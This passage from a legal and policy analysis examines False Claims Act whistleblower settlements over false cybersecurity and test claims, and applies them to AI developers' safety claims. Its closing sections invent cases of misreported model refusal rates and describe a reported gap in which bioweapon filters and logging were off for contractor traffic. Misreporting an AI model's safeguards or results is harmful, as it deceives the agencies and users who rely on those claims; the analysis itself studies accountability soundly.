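| LOGZONE, June 2026 | $507,144 | Lacked required controls on two Navy contracts | Unclear | Unclear |
| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026 | $2.04 million | Lacked required controls on one network | Former employee | $375,823 |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, November 2026 | $13 million | Stored sensitive data in the cloud without proper safeguards | Former cybersecurity director | $2.35 million |

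The median settlement is $3.3 million, although the missing cases could change that figure substantially. Insiders started at least nine of the 12 cases, and those nine account for 79 percent of the money. In seven of the nine, the relators were managers or security specialists. None of the 12 is known to have come from a data miner, though data miners have recently filed almost half of all qui tam suits. Weak security inside a company leaves few traces in public data, and so does an altered test result.

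Some of these insiders sued while they were still employed. Matthew Decker, the chief information officer at Penn State's Applied Research Lab, filed his suit in October 2022 and stayed until March 2023, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025).

The eight known rewards range from $201,250, which two people shared, to $2.6 million, which went to Brian Markus. Defense Daily's *Aerojet Rocketdyne To Pay $9 Million To Resolve Cybersecurity Violations In Contracts* describes his case. Markus received 29 percent of the settlement. A whistleblower can receive at most 25 percent if the government takes over the case, so he presumably pursued it without the government. The median reward was about $1.2 million before any legal fees and taxes. Only three of the eight rewards exceeded the $1.7 million in equity that Kokotajlo risked, and all three came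 from settlements of $9 million or more.

Even the smaller cases could involve years of alleged violations. The Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026) describes claims that ran from April 2020 to December 2023 and concerned a single network. The Washington Times (2026) reported that LOGZONE's alleged failures lasted from May 2021 to March 2025. Sidley Austin's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor, Signals Increased FCA Scrutiny* (2026) interprets that case as a sign of greater scrutiny of the scores contractors give themselves.

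Cybersecurity relators seem to have been paid sooner than the pharmaceutical relators whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed, whose cases lasted 4.9 years on average. Illumina settled less than two years after the relator sued, Penn State after two, MORSECORP after slightly more than two and Georgia Tech after slightly more than three. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FCA Settlement Signals Increased Cybersecurity Focus* (2025) gives a 2022 case number for the suit against Swiss Automation, so it took at least three years. The average for cybersecurity cases will probably rise, because the slowest suits from the same years are still under seal.

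Julie Bracker, the lawyer who brought the Penn State and Georgia Tech cases, told Report on Research Compliance in 2025 that her firm alone had more than a dozen cybersecurity suits under seal and another dozen under investigation. The table leaves out sealed suits and those that relators lost or dropped. It shows that insiders start most of the cases that end in payment, but not how often an insider who sues gets paid.

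### Whether ILC Dover's settlement is a record

ILC Dover and its sister company ILC Astrospace held contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The government alleged that between 2018 and 2024 they claimed payment while knowing they had not met the contracts' cybersecurity requirements. It alleged that they had not kept the required security plan for each of their information systems.

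Whistleblower Law Collaborative, the law firm for the relator, Philip Root, announced the settlement as a record in *ILC Dover Agrees to Pay Record High $13 Million to Settle Cybersecurity* (2026). Smoak (2026), in *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M to Settle Whistleblower-Originated*, also calls it a record, but compares it only with a series of settlements over the past two years. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*, calls it only one of the bigger settlements.

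The more cautious description is safer, because one of the two fiscal 2025 settlements missing from the table may have been larger than ILC's. In April 2025 the two highest settlements under the initiative were about $11 million each, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). But the seven fiscal 2025 settlements in the table add up to $37.9 million, so the other two must have brought in at least $14 million between them. Either way, $13 million is small for a False Claims Act case. One drug company faces a $1.6 billion judgment under the Act.

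### MORSECORP's score of 104

MORSECORP, an engineering company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked for the Army and Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a cybersecurity score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP had put only 22 percent of the required controls in place, according to Alston & Bird.

The company left the 104 in the government's database. Its head of security, Kevin Berich, raised concerns in January 2023, his lawyers told SecurityWeek, and he sued that same year. In March the government served MORSECORP with a subpoena about its cybersecurity. The company updated its score in June, eleven months after the consultant's warning. According to JD Supra, the new score was 57, and there was no sign that anyone had compromised protected information.

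Defendants in these cases usually settle without admitting anything. MORSECORP, however, accepted responsibility for facts listed in the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*, including both scores and the late correction. It also admitted using an outside company to host its emails for more than four years without making sure that the company met federal security requirements.

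These admissions make MORSECORP the best-documented example of a contractor with a false technical score. They do not establish that anyone at the company knew in January 2021 that the score was false. From July 2022, though, the company had the consultant's figure and could hardly claim ignorance. The case also supports the argument for rewarding insiders, because an outsider would have had no reason to suspect a score of 104, while the head of security was in a position to know that a consultant had contradicted it.

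The timing suggests that the investigation prompted the correction, since MORSECORP had done nothing about the score for eight months before the subpoena. The company might have corrected it anyway once it had finished improving its security, but a contractor that waits until then to report the truth is misleading its customer in the meantime.

### Illumina's vulnerable DNA sequencers

Most of the settlements concern a contractor's own computer network, but the Illumina settlement concerned a product the company sold, its DNA sequencing machines, which federal agencies bought between 2016 and 2023. That settlement therefore bears more directly on the safeguards built into an AI model.

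According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that Illumina knew its software had security weaknesses and failed to deal with them properly. The company allegedly neglected security while designing, installing and monitoring the software, and gave too few resources to the staff responsible for that work. The government also alleged that Illumina falsely claimed the software met standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the International Organization for Standardization.

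Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, filed her suit on 8 September 2023. Sidley Austin's *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc* explains that the settlement agreement describes the claims for payment as false whether or not a breach occurred. On that view, agencies lost money when they paid for security they did not get.

No court tested this argument, and the Justice Department said in its announcement that there had been no determination of liability. Some of the allegations would have been hard to prove, because people can reasonably disagree about how many staff a security team needs. A claim that software meets a named standard is easier to check. The settlement covers both kinds of allegation with one payment, so nobody can tell how much the vaguer ones were worth.

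### Georgia Tech's score and its defence

The Astrolavos Lab at Georgia Tech did cyber-defence research for the military. The government alleged that the lab had no written security plan until February 2020 and no antivirus software on its computers and servers until December 2021. The professor in charge did not want the software, and the university allegedly approved the refusal in violation of its own policies.

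In December 2020 Georgia Tech reported a score of 98 for its whole campus. According to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000 to Resolve Civil Cyber-Fraud*, the government considered this false because Georgia Tech had no campus-wide computer system and the score described a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment that would never hold the defence information in question. The university had allegedly received internal warnings that such a score could be misleading, according to Arnold & Porter (2025).

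Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, two senior members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team, sued the university in July 2022. The government joined them in February 2024 and filed its own complaint that August. Most earlier defendants had settled without contesting the case, but Georgia Tech asked the court to dismiss it, as Aerojet Rocketdyne had done in its own case.

According to Crowell & Moring's *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags* (2025), Georgia Tech argued that the cybersecurity rules did not apply because the lab's research did not involve the kind of information they protect. It also argued that its invoices had made no specific statements about cybersecurity, and that its cybersecurity score could not have mattered much to the Defense Department, which had never asked to verify the score and had kept paying after learning of the alleged violations.

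The last argument is a problem for using bounties to make up for weak oversight. Relators are most useful where the customer doesn't check, but a defendant can cite the customer's lack of interest as evidence that the false statement was unimportant. The government replied that the score was a condition for winning the contracts. The judge never ruled on the dispute, because the parties went to mediation and settled in September 2025. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, Georgia Tech's contracting arm "strictly denies" the allegations.

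Crowell & Moring suggests that this defence may explain the low payment and that the government's complaint was at some risk of dismissal. It also offers a simpler explanation, that the contracts were worth only about $31 million. The firm advises government contractors, who have an interest in hearing that contesting a case is worthwhile. Whatever the reason, the two relators waited more than three years for an average of about $100,000, which would not encourage a well-paid specialist to follow them.

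### Copied test results on Ohio's roads

Like MORSECORP, the two Ohio asphalt companies that settled in February 2026 allegedly reported good technical results that their own records did not support. Kokosing Materials paid $17.5 million over results submitted from 2012 to 2024, and Barrett Paving Materials paid $12.5 million over results from 2013 to 2025.

The Justice Department's *Asphalt companies agree to pay $30 million to settle False Claims Act* explains that Ohio requires a company to test each asphalt mix and get the state's approval before starting work on a federally funded road. If a company copied data from an earlier test, a state official would have seen plausible numbers for a real type of asphalt. The alleged fraud lasted 12 years at each company, far longer than MORSECORP's false score did.

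The same relators sued both companies, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. The firm estimates that they received between $2.6 million and $4.4 million from the Kokosing settlement, based on the usual share of 15 to 25 percent. At the same rates, they would have received another $1.9 million to $3.1 million from Barrett. Both estimates are well above most of the cybersecurity rewards.

The asphalt cases show that relators can expose false results even when a public agency reviews every submission. An agency cannot always tell from a test report whether anyone ran the test. Comparing old and new reports might have revealed the copying, and software could now do that easily, but the comparison would not have revealed invented numbers.

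### How the payments compare with the contracts

The False Claims Act allows triple damages, but the settlements with published details came to roughly double the government's supposed loss. Restitution, which repays that loss, made up half of Georgia Tech's $875,000 settlement. It made up $4.3 million of Illumina's $9.8 million, so Illumina paid about 2.3 times the loss. According to HaystackID, which cites an analysis by Arnold & Porter, Aero Turbine paid only about 1.5 times the loss because it had reported itself and cooperated.

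The estimated losses can also be small compared with the contracts. Georgia Tech's restitution was about 1.4 percent of the contracts' $31 million value, and its total payment was about 2.8 percent. The lab had completed research for the military, so the government would have struggled to argue that it had received nothing of value. An AI developer that misstated the refusal rate of a model it sold to an agency could likewise point out that the agency had used the model every day.

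This affects the size of a bounty. The $20 million AI contract from the earlier economic example could produce $60 million in damages if a court treated the whole price as lost. At Georgia Tech's ratio of settlement to contract value, the same contract would produce a settlement of about $565,000. A relator with a 23 percent share, the same as Craig and Koza's, would get $130,000 instead of several million dollars. Georgia Tech's settlement was unusually low, so most cases would probably fall between these figures.

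The payment may also be too small to deter a company. Suppose a commercial contractor earns a 5 percent profit, or $1.55 million, on $31 million of work it won only because of a false score. It would still profit after paying $875,000, even if it was certain to be caught.

Other costs could be more frightening than the settlement payment. Georgia Tech's agreement leaves federal agencies free to bar its contracting arm from future work. That arm signed more than $423 million in government contracts in 2022, according to the government's complaint, and losing a tenth of that business for a year would cost far more than the settlement. The agreement also stops it from charging the government for its legal defence, and Report on Research Compliance points out that such a defence often costs more than the settlement. A large AI developer might also fear a ban from federal contracts, but only if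 it thought the administration was willing to do without its models.

### Whether security claims became more accurate

The number of settlements is a poor measure of whether contractors have become more honest. Cases filed in 2022 and 2023 were settled in 2025, so the jump that year partly reflects older suits. More settlements could mean that contractors were lying more, that more insiders were reporting them, or that the Justice Department was closing cases faster.

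The individual cases give mixed evidence on whether the suits led defendants to improve their security. MORSECORP corrected its score after a subpoena. Georgia Tech's lab had antivirus software by the end of 2021, about seven months before the relators filed their suit, so the suit could not have caused that improvement. ILC Dover's parent company, Ingersoll Rand, told Starks that it learned of the problems after buying the business in June 2024 and had fixed them by October. Ingersoll Rand's inspection may have mattered as much as Root's complaint.

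At Penn State, the alleged failures continued until November 2023, 13 months after Decker sued. The secrecy of a qui tam suit may have been part of the reason, because a company that doesn't know about a complaint has no new reason to fix the problem. With a similar delay, an AI model could be retired before a false claim about its safeguards was corrected. A law could reduce this harm by letting investigators warn the developer's customers, or order a confidential correction, while the suit was still under seal.

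Settlements do not always require a defendant to improve. The Justice Department demanded no corrective action from Georgia Tech or Penn State, according to *Report on Research Compliance*. The settlements were weaker in this respect than the Federal Trade Commission's order against Workado, which restricted the company's future accuracy claims.

Aero Turbine is the most encouraging example because the company and its private equity owner reported the violations themselves. In return, they paid $1.75 million instead of the roughly $2.3 million they would have owed at the usual multiple of two. The possibility that an employee will sue first gives companies another reason to report violations early, although it is impossible to know whether this influenced Aero Turbine. Health Net, by contrast, allegedly ignored warnings from both internal and outside auditors, and the government built that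 case without a relator.

As with AI test results, a better measure of deterrence would be whether the gap between contractors' own scores and outside assessors' scores narrows as the threat of a lawsuit grows. The MORSECORP case provides only one such pair of scores. The Defense Department's new assessment programme should provide many more, but it will also make the effect of bounties harder to isolate, because contractors that expect an inspection have another reason to be honest.

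Outside assessments could also help relators. If a company hides a bad assessment, an insider has a dated document to show the government, much like the consultant's finding at MORSECORP. Mayer Brown expects the stricter certification rules to lead more people to consider reporting, and each new certification is another statement that could turn out to be false.

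## When a false statement counts in law: materiality, falsity and knowledge

The cybersecurity cases ended in settlements, which set no precedent, so they don't show which false statements a court would punish. Judges have addressed that question mainly in disputes over counselling, highway guardrails and HIV drugs. A suit must prove falsity, materiality and knowledge, and it fails if any one is missing, however strong the evidence for the other two.

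### The Escobar decision

A teenage patient at a mental health clinic in Massachusetts died after a bad reaction to medication prescribed during her treatment. Her parents alleged that staff who treated her lacked the licences and supervision that state rules required. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, using payment codes for services such as individual and family therapy, and staff had used identification numbers for particular job titles. Medicaid paid without knowing about the missing qualifications.

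The parents' qui tam suit reached the Supreme Court as *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court that a bill can be fraudulent because of what it leaves out. This applies at least when the bill makes specific representations about the goods or services, and those representations are misleading half-truths because the bill doesn't disclose a breach of a material requirement. Thomas compared the clinic to a job applicant whose résumé lists some past jobs and then "retirement", when the retirement was a prison sentence for a $12 million bank fraud.

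Government contractors must follow thousands of rules, and the Court relied on materiality so that not every undisclosed breach would count as fraud. A falsehood is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the payment of money, or is capable of influencing it. The Court called this standard "demanding". A minor breach doesn't meet it, and it isn't enough for the relator to show that the government could have refused to pay.

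The clinic wanted a simpler test, under which a company would be liable only for breaking a rule that the government had expressly labelled a condition of payment. The Court refused, because an agency that orders guns doesn't have to write into the contract that the guns must shoot. The label alone isn't enough to make a company liable either. If an agency buying health services also requires the contractor to use American-made staplers, using foreign ones without saying so would not be fraud merely because the agency had the right to withhold payment.

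Courts judge whether a rule is material by how the government responds when contractors break it. If the government consistently refuses to pay, and the defendant knows this, the rule is probably material. If the government pays a particular claim in full despite actual knowledge of the breach, that is "very strong evidence" that the rule is not material. Regularly paying similar claims despite such knowledge is also strong evidence that it is not, unless the government has signalled a change of position.

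Many judges have since asked whether the breach goes to the "essence of the bargain", a phrase from one of the opinion's footnotes. *Escobar at Ten* (Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, 2026), a review by three defence lawyers, gives contrasting examples. One appeals court held that a medical practice's lapsed corporate registration was not material, though a doctor's missing medical licence probably would be. The same court allowed a case against a company that supplied armed guards to an air base in Iraq without disclosing that some of them had failed a shooting test. It thought common sense was enough to show that the government would care.

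The three lawyers complain that results between these extremes are hard to predict. That matters for a bounty because a relator's lawyer who cannot estimate the chance of success will want a stronger case or a larger potential recovery before agreeing to file.

### When the government keeps paying

The hardest cases for relators are those where officials hear the allegations and keep paying. Trinity Industries made the ET-Plus, a steel device that fits on the end of a highway guardrail so that the rail doesn't spear a car in a head-on crash. The federal government reimbursed states for installing it. In 2005 Trinity narrowed a channel inside the device from five inches to four, and did not mention the change in the crash-test report it sent to the Federal Highway Administration. Someone at Trinity had estimated in an internal email that the change would save $2 a unit, or $50,000 a year,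 and had suggested making it "with no announcement" if the university engineers who had designed the device agreed. The engineers agreed, and Trinity maintained that it had left the change out of the report by accident.

Joshua Harman, a former customer who hoped to compete with Trinity, measured devices from crash sites and showed the agency the differences in January 2012. He filed a qui tam suit that March, and the government declined to join. In June 2014, a month before the first trial, the agency stated in a memorandum that the ET-Plus had been continuously eligible for federal money since 2005. That trial ended in a mistrial, but a second jury found for Harman. That jury put the government's loss at $175 million, which the Act triples to $525 million. With $138 million in penalties for 16,771 false claims, the judgment came to $663 million.

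The Fifth Circuit threw out the whole sum. Higginbotham (2017), in *Joshua Harman v. Trinity Industries, Inc., et al*, wrote that the government's continued payment does not settle materiality by itself but makes it substantially harder for a relator to prove, and that Harman had not proved it. He thought the danger to drivers strengthened Trinity's position, because officials who wrongly approved a guardrail would be risking lives and so had strong reason to reject a bad one.

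This reasoning relies heavily on regulators' judgment, and an agency that has approved a device for use on roads across the country has a reason to defend its approval. In this case the inference was probably sound, because independent crash tests after the verdict and an inspection of more than 1,000 installed devices supported the agency. The inference would be weaker in a case where nobody had repeated the tests.

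Harman also argued that Trinity had obtained the memorandum by hiding five failed crash tests. Higginbotham accepted that the agency's approval would count for less if officials had not known the facts. But the five tests were of an experimental design that Trinity never sold, and Harman had already told the agency about the narrower channel. Telling the regulator everything before suing can therefore weaken a relator's suit if the regulator does nothing.

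The Ninth Circuit had been more receptive two months earlier. Jeff Campie, a senior quality manager at the drug company Gilead, alleged that the company had used an ingredient from an unapproved Chinese factory in its HIV drugs while claiming that the ingredient came from an approved one in South Korea. When Gilead applied for approval of a Chinese supplier, it allegedly reported that three batches had passed testing, although two had failed. One of the failed batches contained microbes, arsenic, chromium and nickel. Gilead fired Campie in 2009, after he threatened to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

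A trial judge dismissed the suit that Campie brought with Sherilyn Campie, another former employee, partly because the alleged lies were told to the FDA, while other agencies paid for the drugs. Molloy (2017), in *United States ex rel. Campie v. Gilead Sciences*, rejected that reasoning. The federal programmes paid only for drugs with FDA approval, so a lie that secured approval could lead to a payment even if the paying agency never read it. The ruling is an important precedent for false statements to a safety regulator, provided that another part of government pays in reliance on the regulator's decision.

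Gilead pointed out that the FDA had never withdrawn its approval and that the government was still buying the drugs. Molloy conceded that this left the Campies with an "uphill battle", but gave three reasons for letting their case continue. Gilead might have obtained the approval by fraud. The FDA might have had other reasons for leaving the drugs on the market. And the government had kept paying after Gilead stopped using the Chinese supplier, when the drugs no longer had the alleged fault.

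Arnold & Porter's *SCOTUS' New Year's Resolutions Seem Not to Include Revisiting Escobar* (2019) describes the outcome as a split between appeals courts. The cases differ partly in timing, since Harman lost after a trial had established what the agency knew, while the Campies only had to describe a plausible case. The conflict with the First Circuit is sharper. In 2016, that court dismissed a suit over a medical device before any trial. The FDA had left its approval in place for six years after hearing the relator's allegations, and the judges did not want a jury of six people to overrule the agency.

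The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in January 2019, leaving the disagreement unresolved. The Justice Department had told the Court that the Ninth Circuit was broadly right about the law but that the government would ask for the Campies' case to end anyway, according to FDA Law Blog's *The End May Be Here*. A trial judge granted the government's request that November (Arnold & Porter's *At Long Last, Court Grants DOJ's Granston Motion in Campie* (2019)), so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

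Later decisions have depended on what officials actually knew. In *Victoria Druding v. Care Alternatives*, which concerned a hospice company with deficient patient records, the trial judge ended the case mainly because the government had kept paying. The Third Circuit reversed in 2023 because the judge had given that one factor decisive weight while the parties still disagreed about whether the government had actual knowledge. The clinic in *Escobar* lost on the same point when its case returned to the First Circuit, which found no evidence that state officials had known of the breaches when they paid.

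A bill introduced in Minnesota in April 2026 would write this approach into state law. Gibson Dunn reports that under one clause, payment despite knowledge of the fraud would not by itself decide materiality. The change would be modest, since even the judges who ruled against Harman agreed that no single factor decides the question. The clause would stop a court from dismissing a suit on that ground alone, but a jury could still treat continued payment as powerful evidence. It would apply only to claims under Minnesota's own law.

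### Aerojet's partial disclosure

A company can try to protect itself by admitting some of its failings. Aerojet Rocketdyne, the rocket-engine maker that later paid $9 million, had told the government that it did not fully meet the cybersecurity rules in its contracts. In 2015, Brian Markus, its former senior director of cybersecurity, alleged that the company had concealed how far short it fell.

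Aerojet asked the court to dismiss the case and cited substantial evidence that the government had known of the problem and kept paying, according to Mondaq's *We Knew This Day Would Come*. The judge refused in May 2019. An agency that knows a contractor has missed a few requirements has not necessarily accepted a much larger failure to comply. On this view, a partial disclosure protects a company only for the problems it disclosed, and it can mislead if it gives the impression that there are no worse ones.

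The government declined to join the Aerojet Rocketdyne case in 2018. Three years later, two weeks after launching its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, the Justice Department filed a statement of its position on materiality (Linklaters' *The DOJ’s SOI in Aerojet RocketDyne and the court’s summary judgment opinion*). In 2022 the judge refused to end the case before trial (Morrison Foerster's *Cyber Compliance on Trial*). The trial opened on 26 April 2022, and the parties settled before the jury reached a verdict (National Law Review's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Cybersecurity Trial and Settlement*).

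The two rulings are the most useful so far on false descriptions of technical safeguards, but they come from a single trial judge, whom no other court has to follow. The judge decided only that a jury could reasonably side with Markus.

### Promises, half-truths and opinions

Materiality matters only if the statement was false, and breaking a promise does not usually make the promise a false statement. Detroit received federal transport money and certified each year that it "agrees to comply with all federal laws, regulations, and requirements". Relators alleged that reports on its transport service for disabled people counted a ride as on time if the pickup fell within a 40-minute window, when the federal standard was 30 minutes.

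A trial judge ruled for Detroit in 2024 because the city's certifications concerned future conduct rather than past or present compliance, according to Crowell & Moring's *Future Promises of Compliance with Federal Laws Cannot Form the Basis* (2024). The Sixth Circuit agreed in April 2026 in *United States ex rel. Lynn v. City of Detroit*. Detroit had added present-tense wording in 2019, but the alleged breaches were older. Whether a form says "we comply" or "we will comply" can therefore decide whether a relator has a case.

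A promise can still be fraudulent if the person making it never meant to keep it. Under the theory of promissory fraud, or fraud in the inducement, every bill under a contract is false if the company won the contract by lying. The Ninth Circuit accepts this theory, and both Markus and the Campies used it. The Sixth Circuit has never endorsed it for the False Claims Act, and the Detroit relators did not include it in their complaint.

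Courts also disagree about how much a bill must say before an omission makes it a half-truth. Most require a specific representation, such as a payment code. In the case of the guards who could not shoot, the invoices listed only the number of guards and their hours. The Fourth Circuit thought that was enough, because anyone reading the invoices would assume the guards met the contract's basic requirements. The First Circuit observed in 2025 that *Escobar* had not settled whether a bare request for payment implies that the company is entitled to the money.

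A statement about a product can be false even if the product works well. In a 1956 case that Molloy cites, a wholesaler sold its own engine regulators to the government under another manufacturer's labels. It was liable even though the regulators worked just as well. But the quality of the product can affect the damages. Higginbotham suggested that if the altered guardrail devices were worth as much as the originals, the government had lost nothing and would be owed only the penalties. Those averaged $8,250 a claim in Harman's case, so a relator who won a case with few claims over a product that worked could receive very little.

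Opinions are harder still to prove false. The leading case is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), in which investors sued a pharmacy company that had said it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. An opinion can create liability if the speaker does not hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if it misleads by leaving out something important about its basis. Investors who hear a company say "we believe our conduct is lawful" will assume it made some sensible inquiry. They could be misled if it had consulted no lawyer, or if it knew the government took the opposite view.

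The Court added that a company need not disclose every fact that contradicts its opinion, because people expect those who form opinions to weigh conflicting evidence. An insider who knows of one dissenting colleague therefore has a much weaker case than one who knows that nobody did the analysis.

*Omnicare* interpreted securities law, and courts are less settled on when an opinion is false under the False Claims Act. In 2019 the Eleventh Circuit held that a reasonable disagreement between doctors about whether a patient was dying could not by itself make a hospice's bill false. The Third Circuit read falsity more broadly in 2020, holding in an earlier round of the Care Alternatives case that a conflicting medical opinion can be evidence of it. Higginbotham's view of engineering judgement was closer to the Eleventh Circuit's. The rules let engineers judge which design changes needed new crash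 tests, and a dispute over the quality of that judgement was "not the stuff of fraud".

Puffery, the lawyers' term for praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it, is at the bottom of the scale. An example is "We take security seriously." A statement like "We require a password of at least twelve characters" is not puffery, because someone can check it.

### What the company believed

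A relator must also prove scienter, which requires more than carelessness. For years, some defendants escaped liability by pointing to an ambiguous rule. If their lawyers could find a reasonable reading of the rule under which the statement was true, it did not matter what the company had thought when making it.

The Supreme Court ended that defence in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). Medicare and Medicaid pay pharmacies according to their "usual and customary" prices. Two chains had reported their full retail prices while selling many drugs for less through discount programmes. The relators had evidence that the companies believed they should report the discounted prices and tried to hide them from regulators. The Court held unanimously that a defendant's knowledge depends on its own belief at the time, even if the rule was unclear.

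The opinion illustrates this with the example of a driver who passes a sign reading "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". The sign is vague, but the driver can't rely on that vagueness if a police officer has just told them that anything over 50 miles an hour is unreasonable. The decision also undercuts one of Trinity's arguments in the guardrail case, that a reasonable reading of the disclosure rules ruled out fraud, but it does not affect the reason Trinity won.

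In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit applied the new test to a warning a company had received. Drug makers must report the "best price" they give private buyers, which determines the rebates they owe Medicaid. Troy Sheldon alleged that Forest Laboratories had reported prices that were too high because it did not combine the discounts different customers received on the same drug. Bloomberg Government's *Allergan Whistleblower Gets Court to Reopen Drug Fraud Suit* (2026) puts the alleged fraud at $680 million.

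Forest had written to the Medicaid agency asking it to reword the rule so that companies would not have to combine discounts. The agency declined, then allegedly issued guidance stressing that they must. The court held that a jury could infer from this that Forest knew its prices were false or ignored a substantial risk that they were (Gibson Dunn). A trial judge had dismissed Sheldon's suit twice, the second time after *SuperValu*, because the definition of "best price" was ambiguous (Sidley's *Fourth Circuit Highlights Tougher Path to Dismissal of FCA Cases Post-SuperValu*).

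The decision was split. Judge Barbara Keenan would have dismissed the case because, in her view, the law never required companies to combine the discounts, so the prices were not false. In *U.S. ex rel. Sheldon v. Allergan Sales LLC*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that had argued for dismissal, welcomes her dissent. Her point is a reminder that a guilty state of mind does not make a true statement false.

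*Sheldon* makes internal and external warnings very valuable to relators. An engineer's memo, a consultant's report or a regulator's reply can show what a company believed on a particular date, and insiders are the people most likely to know such documents exist. A cautious company might ask fewer questions in writing, but that would be a risky way to avoid liability because deliberate ignorance also counts as knowledge.

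Courts have not settled whether a relator must also prove that the defendant knew the falsehood was material, or at least recklessly ignored that possibility. Some have required this proof, but the Fifth Circuit decided in 2025 that it is unnecessary when the statement was expressly false (Benedetto and colleagues). A company that states a false number therefore has fewer defences in the Fifth Circuit than one that sends a bare invoice and leaves out a breach. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to take up a separate question about knowledge, whether a reading of the law can be so unreasonable that it is itself strong evidence of scienter (U.S. Chamber of Commerce).

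### Buyers, investors and the public

Materiality also depends on who received the statement. A false claim about security on a $2 million contract may be material to the agency that signed it but not to someone buying shares in a company worth billions.

| Audience | Whose reaction counts | What a court looks for |
|---|---|---|
| An agency that pays | The agency itself, judged by its likely or actual behaviour | Past refusals to pay; payment after officials learned the truth; whether the breach affects what the agency bought |
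| Investors | A reasonable investor | A substantial likelihood that the truth would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information |
| Consumers | A consumer acting reasonably | Whether the claim is likely to affect a choice about the product; the Federal Trade Commission presumes that express claims do |

The investor and consumer tests use a hypothetical reasonable person, so one official's indifference can't defeat a claim the way the highway agency's memorandum defeated Harman's. They also cover statements not made to the government.

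The best illustration is the "Security Statement" on the website of SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network management software. In it, the company told customers that it enforced strong passwords and limited each employee's access to what the job required. In December 2020 SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its software updates. The SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that staff had routinely received far more access than they needed and that one password was "solarwinds123".

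Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He treated general praise of the company's security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts as puffery. But he allowed the fraud claim over the Security Statement to continue, because its descriptions of passwords and access controls were specific enough to be false. SolarWinds argued that it had written the statement for customers, but the judge replied that investors could also read a public website, and that security was central to a company selling this kind of software.

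That ruling decided only that the SEC had described a valid claim. The SEC permanently dropped the case in November 2025, before a trial could test the claim. It said the decision was an exercise of its discretion and did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Anyone who had tipped off the SEC about the passwords would have received no reward from the case, even though Engelmayer had allowed the claim to proceed.

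SolarWinds agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to shareholders who had sued over its security claims. The public enforcer recovered nothing over the same events. A relator also has some independence from the government, but less than a shareholder, because the government can ask a judge to end a qui tam suit, as it did with the Campies' suit.

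## How these tests would apply to AI safety claims

No court is publicly known to have decided whether a frontier developer's safety claim was fraudulent, so this section applies the rules on falsity, materiality and knowledge to an invented case. Suppose a federal agency pays a developer $20 million for a year's use of a model, billed in 12 monthly invoices. The contract requires the model to refuse at least 95 percent of the 1,000 dangerous requests in a named test. It also incorporates the developer's system card, and an engineer at the company knows that part of the card is wrong.

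The table gives five versions of the problem, ordered from easiest to hardest for a relator to win. The statements and facts in it are invented and do not describe any real company.

| Rank | Statement in the system card | What the engineer can prove | Main weakness of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The model refused 98 percent of the requests." | The log says 80 percent, and a manager changed the figure | The log may belong to another version of the model |
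| 2 | "A filter checks every answer about dangerous pathogens." | Managers knew the filter was off for some customers | The filter may have worked for the agency |
| 3 | "The model refused 98 percent of the requests." | That was the best of five runs, and the other four fell below 95 percent | The sentence is literally true |
| 4 | "We complied with our safety framework." | Compliance staff thought the framework required a safeguard that the model lacked | The wording allows two readings |
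| 5 | "The overall risk is low." | Colleagues thought the evidence was weak | An honest opinion can be wrong without being false |

Without the agency's payments, enforcement would fall mainly to public officials. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 for allegedly deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, points out that their case is about what the company said, not whether the model is dangerous. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, expects a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several AI companies to use system cards in a similar way.

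### A misreported score

A changed score makes the strongest case because most of the proof is in writing. The agency relied on the score because its contract set a minimum. The reported score was false when the developer sent it, and the true score was 15 points below the minimum. The manager who changed the score knew the reported one was false. There was similar written evidence about MORSECORP's cybersecurity score.

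Fina and Suzor expect AI contractors to argue that they could not have known about a model's flaws, because even its creators can't fully follow how it reaches an answer. That may be a fair defence for a developer whose model behaves worse in use than in tests. It wouldn't help a manager who replaced 80 with 98, because the manager didn't need to understand the model to know the number was wrong.

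The developer's better argument is that the two figures measure different things. A team may test several versions of a model in the week before a release, with different filters switched on, so a badly labelled log could come from a version the developer never sold. An engineer who can't connect the log to the version the agency bought has a much weaker case.

### A safeguard with a gap

Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its safeguards in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that about 50,000 people had this access and that outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. A setting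 intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious traffic.

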